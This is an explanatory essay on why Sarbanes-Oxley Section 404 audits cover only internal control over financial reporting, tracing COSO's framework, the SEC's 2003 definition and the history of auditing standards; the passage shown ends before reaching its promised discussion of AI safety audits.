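# Why Sarbanes-Oxley Control Audits Cover Only Financial Reporting, and What an AI Safety Audit Should Cover

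## Internal control, its audit, and COSO's three kinds of objective

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at several large companies ended in restated accounts and bankruptcies. Section 404 deals with internal control, the processes by which an organisation's board, managers and staff try to ensure it meets its objectives. It requires managers of public companies to report each year on some of these controls and, at larger companies, requires an outside auditor to check them. The audit covers only the controls that keep published financial statements reliable, which accountants call internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). It excludes controls that keep a factory safe or a bank within the law, unless they also affect the accounts.

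Congress and the regulators could have chosen a different scope for Section 404. The COSO framework, which most American companies use to judge their controls, lists three kinds of objective for controls, and Section 404 covers one of them. Lawmakers who now want independent audits of AI companies' safety processes have to make a similar choice, and accountants have an older and more developed vocabulary for it than AI policy does.

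### What a control is, and how an auditor tests one

A control is a step built into a piece of work to prevent or detect errors and theft. Suppose a company orders forty office chairs and the supplier sends an invoice. Before anyone may pay it, a clerk has to find the delivery receipt and check that forty chairs arrived. Matching receipts with invoices is a common example of a control, and the *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) includes it. The guide is an introduction from the Center for Audit Quality, a policy group affiliated with the American accountants' institute. Accountants call the clerk's check a preventive control because it stops the bad payment before it happens. A finance chief who compares each month's spending with the budget might catch the same error weeks later, so that review is a detective control.

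An auditor tests the design of a control and then its operation. Testing the design means checking whether the control would work if everyone followed it exactly. Suppose the clerk who matches the papers can also add new suppliers to the payment system. That clerk could invent a supplier, forge a receipt and send the money to a friend, and careful matching would not prevent it. The usual solution is to split the work between people ("segregation of duties"). In the Center for Audit Quality's example, one employee controls access to the supply room and another keeps the stock records. Two people are less likely to collude than one is to cheat alone, and they are less likely to make the same mistake.

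To test a control's operation, the auditor checks whether people did what the design called for. The auditor draws a sample of the year's payments, pulls the receipt and invoice for each, looks for signs that the clerk compared them before the money left, and may redo the comparison. A sound control fails this test if staff skip it in busy weeks. Auditors also use a walk-through, which *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* describes as following a single transaction from the customer's order through the company's books to the financial statements, and learning along the way where an error could enter. A member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies, wrote the guide in 2006. The PCAOB's *AS 2201 ARM Amendment* requires the auditor's published report to state that the audit covered both design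 and operating effectiveness.

Controls that pass both tests still give only "reasonable assurance". Staff make mistakes, two employees can collude, and a senior manager can tell a junior one to ignore a rule. Cost also limits assurance, because at some point another check costs more to run than it is worth. American securities law defines reasonable assurance as the degree that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs.

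### COSO and the 1992 definition

Auditors were interested in companies' internal controls long before Congress was. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the federal securities markets, traced the history in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003), the release that put Section 404 into effect. Auditors once checked a company's transactions and balances in detail. As they moved to checking samples, they needed to know how far they could rely on the company's own procedures, because they could test less where a control was sound and had to test more where it was weak. "Internal control" was therefore an accounting term, and its meaning changed as the profession's needs changed.

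In 1985, after a run of business failures and fraudulent accounts, five private bodies sponsored the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting, better known as the Treadway Commission after its chairman, former SEC commissioner James Treadway. The sponsors were the American Accounting Association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the Financial Executives Institute, the Institute of Internal Auditors and the National Association of Accountants, which represented management accountants. In its 1987 report, the commission asked the sponsors, among other things, to agree on common guidance about internal control, because companies and auditors were using different concepts of it. The sponsors' joint committee, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), published that guidance in 1992 as *Internal Control–Integrated Framework*.

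COSO defined internal control as a process, carried out by an organisation's board, managers and other personnel, and designed to provide reasonable assurance of achieving objectives in three categories: effective and efficient operations, reliable financial reporting, and compliance with applicable laws and regulations. The 2013 revision of COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* explains that the definition is intentionally broad so that it suits organisations of every type and lets people examine only the controls over reporting, or only those over legal compliance. A law that requires auditors to examine one subset therefore uses the framework in a way COSO intended to allow.

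An operations objective is a goal for how effectively and efficiently an organisation works. COSO's example is an airline that wants 90% of its flights to leave on time. Operations objectives also include protecting assets against loss and maintaining safe operations.

A reporting objective is to make what the organisation reports reliable. In 1992 this meant published financial statements. For a company's sales, this means, for example, recording every sale promptly, at the correct amount and in the right account.

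A compliance objective is the aim of obeying the laws and regulations that apply to the organisation. COSO counts adherence to an organisation's internal policies as an operations matter instead. It imagines a law that limits minors to eighteen hours of work in a school week, and a food company that sets its own limit at fifteen. A manager who gives a teenager seventeen hours has broken the company's rule but not the law, so COSO classes the lapse under operations. The distinction matters when an organisation's most important rules are ones it wrote for itself.

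To meet any of these objectives, an organisation needs five components: a control environment (the standards and tone that the board and senior managers set), risk assessment, control activities such as the clerk's matching, information and communication, and monitoring. COSO draws this as a cube, with the objectives as columns, the components as rows, and the organisation's divisions and units as the third dimension. Each component applies to all three kinds of objective. Hiring competent people, for instance, is part of the control environment, and it helps the company run well, report accurately and stay within the law.

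COSO classifies objectives by purpose, not by department. An accounts department that aims to close its books within five working days is pursuing an operations objective, because managers want the figures early, and the same aim helps the company file with regulators on time. The classification of a control likewise depends on how it is used. A warehouse fence ordinarily serves operations, because it keeps thieves out. If staff count the stock and record any losses, the accounts will be right with or without the fence. But if managers rely solely on running inventory records and nobody counts the stock, the reported figure is accurate only if nothing has been stolen, so in COSO's analysis the fence becomes a reporting control as well.

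### Effective for which objective?

Because the categories are purposes, anyone judging controls has to say which purpose they mean. The 1992 framework treated effectiveness as a separate judgement, with a different meaning, in each category. For financial reporting, "effective" meant that the board and management had reasonable assurance that the company was preparing its published statements reliably. For compliance, it meant they had reasonable assurance that the company was obeying the law. For operations, it meant only that they understood how far the company was achieving its objectives. The airline cannot control snowstorms, so its controls can provide assurance only that managers will learn in good time how many flights are leaving late. The 2013 text relaxed this slightly by allowing that a company may be able to get reasonable assurance of meeting an operations objective where outside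 events are unlikely to interfere, as with a plan to service equipment every 500 hours of use.

In the example of the forty chairs, the clerk matches every receipt with every invoice, so the books show exactly what the company bought and what it paid. The control is effective for financial reporting. But the company may be paying double the market price, which is an operations failure, and the chairs may breach a fire-safety regulation for offices, which is a compliance failure. If an auditor wrote only that "the purchasing controls are effective", the reader wouldn't know which kind of objective was meant and might assume all three.

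Auditors therefore distinguish scope from criteria. The scope is the objective whose controls they examine, and the criteria are the published standard against which they measure those controls. In a Section 404 audit, the scope is ICFR and the criteria usually come from the COSO framework. COSO covers three kinds of objective, but the audit covers only financial reporting. The scope and the criteria can change independently. A foreign company may have its ICFR judged against British or Canadian control guidance, for example, and the scope is still ICFR. When COSO widened its second category from "financial reporting" to "reporting" in 2013, adding non-financial reports and reports for internal use, the scope of Section 404 stayed the same.

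The choice of objective also determines what counts as a serious failure. Under Section 404, that is a material weakness, a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement in the accounts will go undetected. "Material" means large or important enough to matter to investors. The PCAOB's guide gives the example of an employee who earns commission on a sale, approves the loan agreement for it and also reconciles the bank account. Auditors weigh how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard that governs these audits, an auditor who finds one material weakness cannot judge the controls "effective", even if the accounts contain no material error. The standard also does not require auditors to test any control whose failure could not plausibly lead to a material misstatement. A Section 404 auditor therefore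 has no duty to examine a broken safety interlock that may endanger lives unless it could also distort the accounts.

### What Section 404 requires, and of whom

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 required American companies to keep accounting controls well before Sarbanes-Oxley passed in 2002, but flaws in those controls were not made public. An auditor who found poor controls did extra testing to compensate, which the PCAOB's guide calls auditing "around" the flaws, and the company had little reason to fix them.

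Section 404(a) changed this by requiring an internal control report in each annual report. In it, management must accept responsibility for adequate controls over financial reporting and assess whether they were effective at the end of the fiscal year. Section 404(b) requires the firm that audits the company's financial statements to "attest to, and report on" that assessment. An attestation is an independent practitioner's formal conclusion on a subject, measured against stated criteria. The PCAOB's guide interprets the clause as requiring more than a review of how management reached its view, because Section 103 of the Act calls for a report on the auditor's own testing and findings. Some people thought the clause required only that review, which its literal wording might support. Under the present standard, the auditor gives an opinion directly on whether ICFR is effective.

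The SEC writes the rules for companies. In 2003 it adopted a narrow definition of the controls in question, and it requires management to name the framework behind its assessment. The PCAOB, which the Act created, writes the standards for auditors and inspects their work. Under its standard AS 2201, the auditor uses the same framework as management. The PCAOB's standards need the SEC's approval. For example, Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that in November 2026 the SEC cleared the board's new standard on quality control within audit firms to take effect on December 15. Amendments to AS 2201 take effect on the same day, but they do not change the audit's objective.

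Nearly every company that files annual reports with the SEC must provide the management assessment. Far fewer need the auditor's attestation, and whether a company needs one depends mainly on its public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) sets out the current rules, which require an attestation from companies with a float of $75 million or more, with two large exceptions. Companies with annual revenue under $100 million are generally exempt as long as their float stays below $700 million. "Emerging growth companies" are also exempt. A company can keep that status for up to five years after it first sells shares to the public, but loses it sooner if it grows past certain limits, such as $1.235 billion in annual revenue. Of the 5,976 companies that filed on domestic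 forms in 2024, 51.9% were in the class of smaller filers that need no attestation.

That share may rise steeply. On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to require attestation only from companies with a public float of at least $2 billion and at least five years of public reporting. According to the SEC's fact sheet, *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), these companies make up 19.2% of public companies and account for 93.5% of total public float. The SEC argues that compliance costs weigh most on small companies and discourage firms from going public, though it grants that an auditor's attestation makes management's disclosures more reliable and can reveal weaknesses that management missed. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a comment letter that Congress meant the lighter regime for emerging companies to be temporary, and that the proposal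 would make it the permanent default for about 81% of companies. The plan was still a proposal at the end of October 2026. It would change how many companies need the audit, but the audit would still cover only financial reporting.

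## How the audited scope was narrowed to financial reporting

The limit to financial reporting is much older than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Accountants set most of it between the 1940s and the 1990s, as they worked out how much of a company's internal control an auditor had to consider before signing an opinion on the accounts. Congress wrote parts of their answer into law in 1977 and 1991. The scope of the audit was already largely settled when Congress drafted Section 404 in 2002 and extended the audit to public companies in general.

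### Accounting controls and administrative controls

Since 1941 the SEC has required auditors to consider a company's internal controls when they plan an audit of its financial statements. In 1949 the American Institute of Accountants, the predecessor of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), defined internal control broadly. Its definition covered a company's plan of organisation and all the coordinated methods the company uses to safeguard its assets, check that its accounting data are accurate and reliable, "promote operational efficiency", and encourage staff to follow management's policies.

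In the terms COSO later adopted, only checking accounting data is a reporting objective, and the other three purposes are mainly operations objectives. The accountants of 1949 did not mention obeying the law.

An auditor who took this definition literally would have had to assess whether production was well scheduled before giving an opinion on the accounts. According to the SEC's 2003 release, the early definitions were mainly attempts to identify the part of internal control that mattered to an audit, but they did not give auditors the guidance they wanted. In later definitions, accountants called the controls relevant to an audit "internal accounting controls" and all others "administrative controls".

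In the example of the forty chairs, the clerk's matching of receipts with invoices is an accounting control. A rule that buyers must get three quotations before ordering furniture would be an administrative control. It may save a good deal of money, but the books will show the correct price whether or not the buyer follows it. Administrative controls still counted as internal control, but an auditor of financial statements could generally leave them to management.

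### The 1977 Act and the accounting half

Congress first legislated on internal control after a scandal about illegal payments. Starting in 1973, the Watergate Special Prosecutor's work alerted the SEC to companies that had used corporate money for illegal political contributions in the United States. The SEC investigated and found widespread undisclosed payments of questionable legality, both at home and abroad. In May 1976 it reported to the Senate Banking Committee and recommended, among other things, a law to make corporate books more accurate and audits more reliable.

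The result was the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. For its provisions on controls, Congress took over language from Statement on Auditing Standards No. 1, part of the accounting profession's own rulebook for auditors. The Act requires companies to keep a system of "internal accounting controls" that gives reasonable assurance on four points:

- Staff carry out transactions only as management has authorised.
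- They record transactions so that the company can prepare financial statements under generally accepted accounting principles (the standard American accounting rules) and keep track of its assets.
- Only people whom management has authorised can get access to the assets.
- At reasonable intervals, someone compares the recorded assets with those that actually exist and acts on any differences.

This list omits the administrative half of internal control. It also omits any general duty to have controls that keep a company within the law, even though Congress was responding to lawbreaking. Congress banned the bribery of foreign officials in separate provisions and used the control provisions to make bribes harder to hide, since a bribe has to leave a bank account and be entered in the books under some description. But these controls are weak against a payment that senior managers want to make,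 because the first test is whether management authorised it.

In 1988, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board replaced the two categories with a single term, "internal control structure", in Statement on Auditing Standards No. 55. The structure consisted of the control environment, the accounting system and control procedures. Auditors now had to consider more than before, including the attitude of the board and senior managers, which few people would have called an accounting control. The purpose was still to audit the financial statements, so the change widened the range of evidence without adding an operations or compliance objective.

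The new standard was narrower than the old on one point. Statement No. 1 had made safeguarding assets a primary objective of accounting control, but the board now treated it as one part of control procedures. The 1977 Act did not change with the auditing standards, and securities law kept using the term "internal accounting controls" after auditors had dropped it.

### COSO's reporting volume and the objections of the GAO

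COSO's 1992 definition restored the breadth that auditors had been setting aside and added compliance with the law. But COSO also published a separate volume with the framework, *Reporting to External Parties*, for companies that issued or were considering public reports on their controls, and it limited that guidance to controls over the preparation of published financial statements. A board could use the framework to judge how well its factories were run or whether its staff obeyed pollution laws, but a public report that followed COSO's guidance would tell shareholders only about controls over the accounts.

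The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies and programmes for Congress, objected within weeks. In *Comments on Treadway Commission's Report on Internal Controls* (1992), dated October 30, it made six complaints. It said that COSO had failed to encourage companies to evaluate their controls over compliance with laws and regulations, and had left safeguarding assets out of the controls over financial reporting. It also said that COSO did not advocate public reporting even on financial reporting controls, and did not recognise how much an outside auditor could contribute to evaluating them. Finally, it objected that COSO gave audit committees no specific guidance and encouraged companies to report only some of their control deficiencies.

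The GAO had a practical reason to object at the time. In 1991 Congress had passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which required larger banks to report on their controls and have accountants attest to them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, was writing the regulations and had cited COSO's report as an example of an acceptable control standard. Donald Chapin, an assistant comptroller general at the GAO, wrote that the report might lead managers to pay less attention to internal controls. He addressed his criticism to COSO's chairman, Robert May, but sent it to the FDIC as part of a filing on the regulations.

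May replied that COSO had done exactly what the Treadway Commission asked, to establish a common definition and a standard of measurement. He accused the GAO of wanting managers and auditors to report publicly on a wide range of controls, and said COSO had not taken on the project for that purpose. *The name of the GAO's game is more legislation*, an article from the Financial Executives Institute (FEI), records the exchange. FEI was one of COSO's five sponsors and plainly took COSO's side.

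The institute told its readers that the GAO wanted to push internal controls "beyond financial reporting and into operations". This made the GAO's request sound somewhat wider than it was. In its list of complaints, the GAO asked for more attention to legal compliance and the protection of assets, and did not mention efficiency. The description had some basis, because COSO classed the protection of assets mainly as an operations objective. Gaylen Larson, the chief accounting officer of Household International and chairman of COSO's project advisory council, described the dispute more precisely. He thought the GAO's real agenda was to get outside auditors to examine internal controls, and that the COSO report put this at risk.

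COSO made a limited concession on assets in *Internal Control* (1994), an addendum to the reporting volume that offered companies a way to cover the safeguarding of assets in their public reports. COSO made no similar addition for legal compliance.

Meanwhile, the AICPA had created an attestation service with the same narrow scope. Its 1993 Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 2, "Reporting on an Entity's Internal Control Structure over Financial Reporting", set out how accountants should examine and report on management's assertions about its financial reporting controls. *Management's Report on Internal Control, and the Accountant's Response* (Aldridge and Colbert, 1994) explained how management would prepare its report using COSO and how the accountant would respond under the new standard. It also discussed the new business this could bring accountants. So nine years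 before Section 404, a company could already hire an accountant to do much the same job, with COSO as the criteria and financial reporting as the scope.

In 1995 the AICPA extended COSO's definition to ordinary audits of financial statements. Its amended standard, *Consideration of Internal Control in a Financial Statement Audit*, revised the 1988 definition to match COSO's. It also dropped the word "structure" from the title, which helps show where Congress found the language of Section 404.

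### What Congress took from the banking law

*Senate Report 107-205* explains the Senate Banking Committee's plan for control reports. It cites one witness on the subject, Charles Bowsher, who had led the GAO during the quarrel with COSO. Bowsher told the committee in March 2002 that managers of public companies should file an annual statement on internal controls with the SEC, signed by the chief executive and chief financial officer and reviewed by the auditor. The GAO had made a similar recommendation in 1996. The AICPA and the Public Oversight Board, which then oversaw the profession's self-regulation, had supported it, but the SEC had not adopted it.

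The committee noted that Congress had enacted "a similar requirement" for banks in 1991. Section 404 requires management to state its responsibility for "establishing and maintaining an adequate internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting". The same thirteen words appear in the 1991 law and in the current regulations under it, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Annual Independent Audits and Reporting Requirements* (2009). Auditors used the term "internal control structure" in 1988, and it was still current when Congress wrote the banking law, but by 2002 they had been using COSO's term "internal control" for seven years. A committee drafting from scratch with the auditing standards of the day would probably not have chosen the older term. The committee's report doesn't record any senator saying that the drafters copied the phrase, but the identical wording and the reference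 to 1991 make it very likely that they did.

If they did copy it, they left one duty out of Section 404. Bank managers must also assess whether the bank complied during the year with the safety and soundness laws that the FDIC and other bank regulators designate, state a conclusion, and disclose any violations. The omission affected managers more than auditors, because the accountant's attestation under the current banking rules also covers only financial reporting controls. In the banking law's first years, accountants did some compliance testing too. Current regulations require the compliance assessment from banks with at least $1 billion in assets, and the attestation on financial reporting controls from those with at least $5 billion.

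It is harder to establish whether Congress considered a wider audit. The committee's explanation of the control requirement mentions no alternative scope. This is some evidence that senators did not seriously debate an audit of operations or compliance controls, because elsewhere in the report the committee described options it had considered and rejected. For example, it had considered banning auditors from all consulting work for their clients, and making accountants wait two or three years, instead of one, before taking a senior job at a company they had audited. A staff discussion or a private proposal could still have gone unrecorded.

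Some of the committee's language is broad. Bowsher spoke of "internal controls" without limiting them to financial reporting, and the committee did the same in its summary of Section 404. Someone who read only the summary could think that auditors would examine every kind of control. Bowsher also quoted the GAO's 1996 finding that an auditor's report on controls could give assurance about data beyond those in traditional financial statements. This is the closest the committee came to a wider scope, but it still concerns the reliability of information. In COSO's current terms, it would be a broader reporting objective and would not cover how well a company runs or whether it obeys the law.

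Other parts of the report point to a financial scope. The committee gave its purpose as better reporting and greater investor confidence, which matches the aim stated at the opening of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*: to protect investors by making corporate disclosures more accurate and reliable. The committee also brought the accounting half of internal control into the law through Section 103, which sets out what the PCAOB's auditing standards must contain. That section required auditors to describe their testing of the systems that companies keep under the 1977 Act and of companies' controls over receipts and spending.

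The committee also expected the work to cost little. It wrote that good audits already included extensive testing of controls, and that it did not intend the auditor's evaluation to be a separate engagement or a reason to charge more. Companies would later dispute that expectation, which makes sense only for controls that affect the accounts. An auditor of financial statements might already have tested how a company approves payments, but would have had no reason to test its safety inspections and could not have started without extra staff and fees.

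### The SEC's proposal and the 25 comments

Congress left the detailed rules to the SEC. On October 22, 2002, the SEC proposed to define "internal controls and procedures for financial reporting" as controls that pertain to preparing external financial statements that are fairly presented under generally accepted accounting principles. It referred to section 319 of the auditing standards for the details, where the AICPA had put its 1995 version of the COSO definition. The SEC knew that this text came from COSO but cited the auditing standard because it thought the standard was more formal and easier to obtain.

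More than 200 letters addressed the wider package of proposals, and 61 of them dealt with Section 404. Twenty-five commenters discussed the definition. By the SEC's count, 11 found it appropriate or generally agreed with it, and 14 opposed it. Most of the recorded objections were not about the definition's narrow scope.

Two opponents thought the definition too complex to clear up the confusion about what internal control meant. Several, including the American Bar Association's committees, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and PricewaterhouseCoopers, wanted the SEC to refer to COSO directly. They pointed out that Section 319 covered how auditors should take controls into account when planning an audit, but gave managers no standard for deciding whether controls were effective. Deloitte, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers wanted the SEC to use the term "internal control over financial reporting"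 instead, because it was closer to the language auditors already used.

The SEC wrote that "a few" commenters asked for a considerably broader definition that would include controls associated with enterprise risk management (how a company handles risks of all kinds across the business) and corporate governance. It did not name these commenters or say how many there were.

The tally is somewhat loose, because the SEC listed the AICPA, the Institute of Internal Auditors and Compass Bancshares among the eleven supporters but also cited them for changes that it attributed to opponents. Evidently a commenter could accept the scope and still dislike the drafting. The figures of eleven and fourteen are therefore a poor measure of how many people wanted auditors to look beyond financial reporting, and the SEC's account suggests that few did.

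In the final rules, published in June 2003, the SEC adopted the new name, internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), and rewrote the definition. It kept the scope, citing the wording of Section 404, the cost to companies and the traditional limits of accountants' work. It defined ICFR as a process, designed by or under the chief executive and chief financial officer and carried out by the board, managers and staff, to provide reasonable assurance that financial reporting is reliable. The process must include three sets of policies and procedures. The first is for keeping records that accurately reflect the company's transactions and what it does with its assets. The second gives reasonable assurance that staff record transactions properly and that the company receives and spends money only as management and directors have authorised. The third gives reasonable assurance that the company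 will prevent, or detect in time, any unauthorised use of assets that could materially affect the financial statements.

The SEC took the parts of its definition about records and authorised spending from Section 103, which resembles the 1977 Act. Congress had used the accountants' own Statement No. 1 in writing that Act. The SEC said its definition was consistent with the 1977 description of internal accounting controls, and acknowledged that it had adopted only the part of COSO's definition that pertains to financial reporting.

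### From the definition to the auditor's tests

The PCAOB still had to turn the definition into instructions for auditors. In April 2003 it temporarily adopted the profession's existing auditing and attestation standards. It then drafted its own and issued Auditing Standard No. 2 in 2004. In January of that year, *Internal Control Reporting* (Ramos and Durak, 2004), an AICPA guide for companies, described what the draft would involve and told managers that they did not need to consider controls over operating efficiency.

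Under the draft, management started from the financial statements when choosing which controls to test. It had to identify the significant accounts and disclosures, then the "relevant assertions" behind each one. An assertion is something that a figure implies. If a balance sheet shows $10 million of stock, the company is asserting that the stock exists, that the company owns it and that $10 million is a fair value. Management then had to test the controls that would prevent or catch an error in those assertions, and the auditor had to check that it had done so. At a company where purchases were a significant account, management would have to test the matching of invoices with receipts. It would not ordinarily have to test the rule about three quotations, because no figure in the accounts implies that the company got a good price.

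The controls on the PCAOB's list followed the same logic. They included controls over how staff start, record and process transactions, the choice of accounting policies, anti-fraud programmes, and the closing of the books at the end of the period. The list also included general controls over computer systems, because other controls depended on them. A Section 404 auditor might therefore examine who can change a company's software, because a bad change could corrupt the accounts.

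The draft also limited how far auditors could rely on tests by the company's own staff. Auditors had to do their own work on the control environment, the closing of the books and any control with a pervasive effect on the financial statements. They could make limited use of the company's tests for unusual transactions and high-risk accounts, and full use of them for routine processing. The PCAOB was asking for a thorough examination of controls over financial reporting, which helps to explain why companies complained about the burden even though the scope excluded most of what they did.

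In a speech about the lessons of 2004, a member of the PCAOB recalled auditors repeatedly saying that twenty years earlier they had regularly done the kind of testing Auditing Standard No. 2 required as part of their annual audits. If they remember correctly, the standard made a type of work that had fallen out of use compulsory and public, without extending audits to a new part of the company.

By 2007 the argument was about cost. The Congressional Research Service (2007) reported that in April the SEC's commissioners had endorsed a plan to work with the PCAOB on standards that would be easier for small companies. In May the SEC approved somewhat relaxed guidelines for them. Management's report and the auditor's attestation were both still reports on ICFR in the SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), published that June.

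That same year, the PCAOB replaced its 2004 standard with Auditing Standard No. 5. Auditors still had to give an opinion on the controls, but no longer had to give a second one on management's assessment of them. The PCAOB also told auditors to concentrate on the areas where a material misstatement was most likely. These changes reduced the amount of testing without changing the audit's scope. Under the standard, now numbered AS 2201, auditors still start from the financial statements when choosing which controls to test.

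## What internal control over financial reporting includes and leaves out

Auditors who work back from the financial statements find some controls that are only partly about the accounts, such as the lock on a storeroom or the check that a factory has stayed within its pollution permit. Whether a Section 404 audit covers such a control depends on the SEC's 2003 definition of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), which has an opening passage and three numbered clauses.

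### The definition, clause by clause

The SEC's opening passage puts the process under the chief executive and chief financial officer, whereas COSO's definition doesn't single out any officers. These two must also certify the company's reports under Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so they can't easily leave controls to the accounts department. The board matters too. The SEC recalled that it had said in a 1981 policy statement that a good control environment depends on directors and top managers who make clear what they expect, reward people who conform and punish breaches.

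The process is meant to make financial reporting reliable, including financial statements "for external purposes" that follow generally accepted accounting principles. The definition doesn't cover a monthly cost report that only the plant manager reads, though it may cover the records behind that report because they also feed the published accounts. It does cover financial statements that a company prepares for a regulator.

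Clause 1 requires accurate and fair records "in reasonable detail". The 1977 Act uses nearly the same words about a company's books. In a 2002 case involving Microsoft, the SEC counted memoranda and internal reports, as well as ledgers, among those books.

Clause 2 covers the recording of transactions and the authorisation of receipts and spending. If the directors approve the purchase of a rival firm at twice its worth, the payment still satisfies clause 2. Accountants may later have to write down the value of the purchase. ICFR includes the controls over that write-down, but not the quality of the directors' judgement.

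The SEC took these two clauses from Section 103, so management must assess the same matters that auditors must evaluate. A few commenters had warned that leaving the clauses out would cause confusion.

Clause 3, on safeguarding assets, covers their unauthorised acquisition, use or disposal only where the effect on the financial statements could be material. It needed the most explanation because it brought into ICFR a subject that COSO had placed elsewhere.

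### Safeguarding of assets

In its 1992 framework, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) classed the protection of resources as an operations objective, alongside performance and profitability. A shop that loses stock to thieves has less to sell, even if its bookkeeping is good. COSO also noted that reporting and compliance objectives rest mainly on standards set by outsiders, while operations objectives do not. Preventing theft fits the operations category fairly well, because no accounting rule sets how much shoplifting a shop should tolerate, and the owner has to weigh the losses against the cost of guards.

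COSO recognised a second aim, showing any loss correctly in the accounts, and classed it as financial reporting. A company that followed COSO's guidance in 1992 could therefore tell shareholders that its reporting controls were effective without considering how well it prevented theft.

The GAO and others objected that such a report would not fully meet the requirements of the 1977 Act. In its 1994 addendum, COSO still classed safeguarding assets as part of operations, but accepted that some readers of a public report would reasonably expect it to cover unauthorised use of assets. COSO therefore defined a new subset of controls for companies to add to their reports, covering only losses that could materially affect the financial statements.

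The SEC copied that definition into clause 3 almost word for word. It reasoned that management's reports under Section 404 would be public, and that the companies writing them were also subject to the 1977 Act. Without an explicit clause, companies might have disagreed about whether safeguarding was part of ICFR.

When COSO revised its framework in 2013, it left the safeguarding of assets primarily under operations, while accepting that safeguarding may also bear on reporting and compliance. Some of the people it consulted wanted safeguarding to be a separate category, and others thought it belonged in every category. The SEC counts some safeguarding controls as part of ICFR, so a company that uses COSO to judge its ICFR has to include some controls that COSO would ordinarily class as operations controls.

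COSO's warehouse example shows how to tell which controls serve financial reporting. The warehouse has a fence and a gatekeeper, who checks that someone has authorised each movement of goods. Suppose the company's records show 1,000 drums of paint worth $200 each, and thieves climb the fence and take 100. If staff count the drums before the company prepares its accounts, they find 900 and write off $20,000, so the accounts are correct. The company has met its reporting objective even though the fence didn't prevent the theft.

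Now suppose nobody counts the stock, and the company relies on perpetual inventory records, a running total that staff update whenever they log goods in or out. The theft was not recorded, so the records still show 1,000 drums and the balance sheet overstates the stock by $20,000. The figure is reliable only if the fence and the gatekeeper keep unrecorded losses small, so they are now financial reporting controls, along with the controls over the inventory records themselves.

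COSO pointed out that a company may well rely on running stock records for its interim accounts. For example, a company that counts its stock every December might use those records for its spring and summer figures. The fence would then support the quarterly accounts, even though the December count protects the annual ones.

The PCAOB applied the same reasoning in *Safeguarding of Assets*, an appendix to its first standard on these audits, which was issued in 2004 and published by the SEC. Its example is a company that attaches security tags to its inventory and counts the goods in time for its quarterly and annual reports. If the tags fail but the count works, the company has no material weakness, or even a significant deficiency, the next grade down, because the count prevents a material misstatement even though it doesn't prevent theft. The reasoning holds under the current standard, because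 a material weakness still depends on the risk of a misstatement.

A company could therefore lose a tenth of its inventory every quarter and still have effective ICFR, provided it recorded and disclosed the losses properly. COSO defended this in the addendum by arguing that readers of the accounts would see the losses and could consider whether to act. Disclosure is a reasonable protection for shareholders, who can sell their shares or replace the board, but it works less well when the thing lost is dangerous and the people at risk don't own shares.

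The PCAOB also excluded business continuity and contingency planning from ICFR, because a plan for keeping the company running after a flood does not affect its present ability to record and report transactions. COSO's broader definition of internal control covers such plans only partly. COSO treated a computer disaster recovery plan as a management action outside internal control. Procedures for checking that staff had designed the plan properly and put it into effect did count as control activities, but a Section 404 auditor has no duty to test them.

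### Laws, fines and the accounts

The SEC left controls over legal compliance out of ICFR, except those that help a company comply with laws "directly related to the preparation of financial statements", such as the SEC's own financial reporting requirements. The exception is needed because a company can't prepare reliable published accounts while ignoring the rules on what they must contain.

The SEC linked the exception to an existing auditing standard, which told auditors to consider whether a company was complying with laws that had a direct and material effect on its financial statements. Tax law is one example, because it determines how much a company owes on its profits, and that amount goes into the accounts. If the tax department misreads the law, the figure is wrong. A law that limits how much waste a factory may pour into a river doesn't directly determine any figure in the accounts.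 A company can break it and still record its sales, wages and stock correctly.

Breaking the waste law may still cost the company money. Accountants call a possible loss that depends on a future event, such as a court's decision, a loss contingency. Under American accounting rules, a company must record the loss as an expense if it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If the loss is only reasonably possible, or the company can't estimate it, the company generally describes it in the notes to the accounts. If the chance of a loss is remote, the company usually needs to do neither.

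Suppose a factory spills solvent into a river in November, and the company's lawyers expect a fine of about $8 million the following spring. The company should record the $8 million in that year's accounts, even though no court has imposed the fine yet. It therefore needs controls to ensure that the lawyers learn of the spill, that the estimate of the fine is sensible, and that the estimate reaches the accountants. These controls are part of ICFR, and an auditor who finds that factory managers routinely hide spills from head office may well have found a material weakness.

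The valve inspection that should have prevented the spill is not part of internal control over financial reporting. That would be true even if the company had ten spills a year and paid ten fines, as long as it recorded each fine on time and at the right amount. Like the stock count at the warehouse, the estimate of the fine lets the company accurately report a loss it failed to prevent.

Some compliance work therefore comes into the audit indirectly. An auditor may read letters from regulators, ask lawyers about pending cases and check how the company tracks claims. The auditor may learn a lot about how often the company breaks the law, but the audit opinion concerns whether the company can account for the financial consequences.

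### Disclosure controls and procedures

Public companies have to tell investors many things that never appear as figures in the accounts, such as the risks they face and the lawsuits against them. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses the reliability of this wider information by requiring the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. Section 906 requires a further certification that carries criminal penalties.

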